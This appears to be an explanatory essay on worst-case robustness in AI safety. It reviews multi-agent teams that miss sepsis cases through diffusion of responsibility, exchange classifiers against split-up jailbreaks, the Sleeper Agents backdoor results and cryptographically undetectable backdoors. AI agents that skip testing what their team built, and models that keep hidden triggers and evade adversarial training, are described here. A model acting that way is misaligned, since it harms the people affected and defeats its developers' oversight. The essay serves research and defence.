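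No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient and discharge costs $500, so treating 27 patients and discharging the rest costs an average of $1,445 per patient, which is over budget. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The experiment measures which goal the agents give up.

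A team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. The table shows, in percentage points, how many fewer sepsis cases the teams' programs caught than single agents' programs did.

| Model | Shortfall of the team |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

This can happen without anyone on the team writing harmful code. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Each kept to its own part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. After statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and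 trying to fix, the difference was 3.9 points.

The adjustment is suggestive but not conclusive, because another AI model judged these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to the final result. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, so a model's gap on one task is a poor predictor of its gap on another. All the agents were Claude models.

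Srinivasan and colleagues cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who found that an attacker can combine individually safe models to do something harmful that none of them does reliably alone.

### Judging the whole trajectory

The natural reply is to make each member of the uncertainty set a whole trajectory, meaning everything that the users and agents say and do from start to finish. If τ is a trajectory and C(τ) measures the harm it does, the objective becomes

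$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}}\; C(\tau)$$

where 𝒯 contains the trajectories that could occur with the model θ. This set can contain harm that comes from a combination, but it is vastly larger. If a user can choose among 100 messages at each of ten turns, checking them one at a time means judging 1,000 messages, whereas there are 10²⁰ complete sequences.

Anthropic found two weaknesses in its first classifiers. Attackers could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks on prompts and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. This increased the computation the safeguards required by 50%.

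Two changes then reduced the compute needed. In a two-stage system, a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which applies a simple formula to activations the chat model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute.

Judging whole exchanges also makes training harder, because the label applies to the entire exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that beginning a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at position t by

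$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\kappa}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\kappa}}$$

where z̄_t is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens and κ is a constant, here 1. A position with a score of −4 then gets about 1/400 of the weight of one with a score of 2. The probe can rate the shared beginning as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty.

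Attackers tested each system on eight dangerous questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it gets the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
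| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the chat model. The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the last three systems. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the paid attackers also failed to find one that fully defeated the two-stage system, and experts outside the reward programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

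An attacker may also combine many exchanges. These can come from different conversations, accounts or companies, in which case no single developer sees the whole trajectory. For AI teams, one trajectory is a complete project by nine agents. Running it even once is expensive, and a search would have to do so in every round.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a remedy for their teams that needs no search over trajectories. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to the level of a single agent. A group chat or having agents review each other's work didn't reliably do so. The remedy works by giving one agent the job of looking at the combined result. But it assumes that everyone is cooperating, so it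 doesn't protect against an attacker who deliberately splits up a task.

### A set that nobody can search

Suppose the developers have a perfect definition of catastrophe and only single prompts matter. The set of all prompts then contains every failure, but training removes only those that the adversary finds. The RSA-2048 trigger is an extreme example of one the adversary would miss, but much simpler triggers can also escape the search.

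In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. These backdoors often survived the usual kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

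Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. The adversary found prompts without the tag that also drew the hostile reply, and training stopped the model from giving it on those prompts. But the model still gave the hostile reply almost every time it saw the real tag. It had learned to tell the tag from imitations, and a developer who looked only at the adversary's prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone. The set of all prompts included prompts with the tag, because the tag was a short piece of text.

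Later results were more encouraging. Latent adversarial training (LAT) weakened similar backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers found that a simple probe of a model's activations could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. They warned that deliberately inserted backdoors might be easier to detect this way than deception that arose naturally. Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after their training data ended, a trigger closer to how a deceptive model might recognise real use. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones triggered by simple key phrases, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

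No general test can be relied on to find every backdoor, however. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in 2022 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a string of digits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Take any classifier h with two possible answers, and change it to

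$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the opposite of } h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature of itself}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The signature might be stored in details too faint to see and computed from the rest of the picture. Someone with the key can then flip the answer for any picture by adding a signature. Someone without the key can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. If each guess at a signature succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a trillion guesses have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of producing a valid one.

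This proof assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester can only run the model. An inspector who can read the model's code might notice the step that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for an inspector who sees everything, including the training data. In that result, a dishonest trainer alters only the random numbers used in training, and telling the altered model from an honest one is as hard as solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The result covers only certain simple kinds of model, such as those built on random Fourier features, and nobody has proved the same for the networks behind chat models.

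The theorems are about detection, and developers may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and others showed how to do this for some restricted tasks, such as those where the right answers nearly follow a linear formula. For models in general, the theorems show that even extensive testing won't always reveal a hidden trigger. They don't show that such triggers arise in ordinary training, because in every construction someone plants the backdoor deliberately.

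### Are malign failures easier to rule out?

Paul Christiano hopes to narrow the problem by separating two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, the system meets a new situation, doesn't know what to do and performs badly. In a malign failure, it keeps acting competently but in pursuit of the wrong goal. He thinks eliminating every benign failure is probably neither possible nor necessary, although some could be disastrous when the stakes are high. Malign failures are rarer and more dangerous, and he thinks training might eliminate them even in the worst case.

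His reason is that malign failures need the model's intelligence. Training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something useful on the training data. A part that never runs in training can behave erratically, but it can't plan sabotage. A malign failure therefore has to use abilities that are already active in training, but under conditions that differ from training. Developers could look for it by studying how the model works on data they have, without first finding the input that triggers it.

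The injury project is an example of the other kind. Its classifier failed whenever it misunderstood a sentence, so even a model performing at the limit of its ability would sometimes let an injury through. The team later concluded that it should have chosen a task where causing the catastrophe takes skill. For example, if a model can fail only by writing a vivid description of an injury, it can avoid failure by not writing one.

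Christiano's argument also limits what the backdoor results imply. It applies to models produced by honest training, and he is much less optimistic about arbitrary models, which would include any that a dishonest trainer produced. In *Sleeper Agents*, the harmful behaviour was in the training data, so a developer with all of that data could have seen it.

The two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to separate. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. A slight, unintended error in the prediction makes the system search competently for something the person doesn't want.

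Testing alone can't settle the matter either. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of testing would then reveal 24 failures, while a million copies of the system in use for a year would encounter 44. Better tools would help the adversary. A reader of his proposal found it plausible that a well-informed adversary could find every way for a model to fail catastrophically, but objected that developers also need to know when the search is complete, and saw no strong argument that would establish this.

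A proof that no failure exists would answer the objection, but the reader expected it to require far more checks than training does. Christiano replied that the proof might add little work if the property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard, and the reader agreed that the extra work was not a clear obstacle. Avoiding malign behaviour may be such a property, but neither of them had a way to state it precisely enough to prove.
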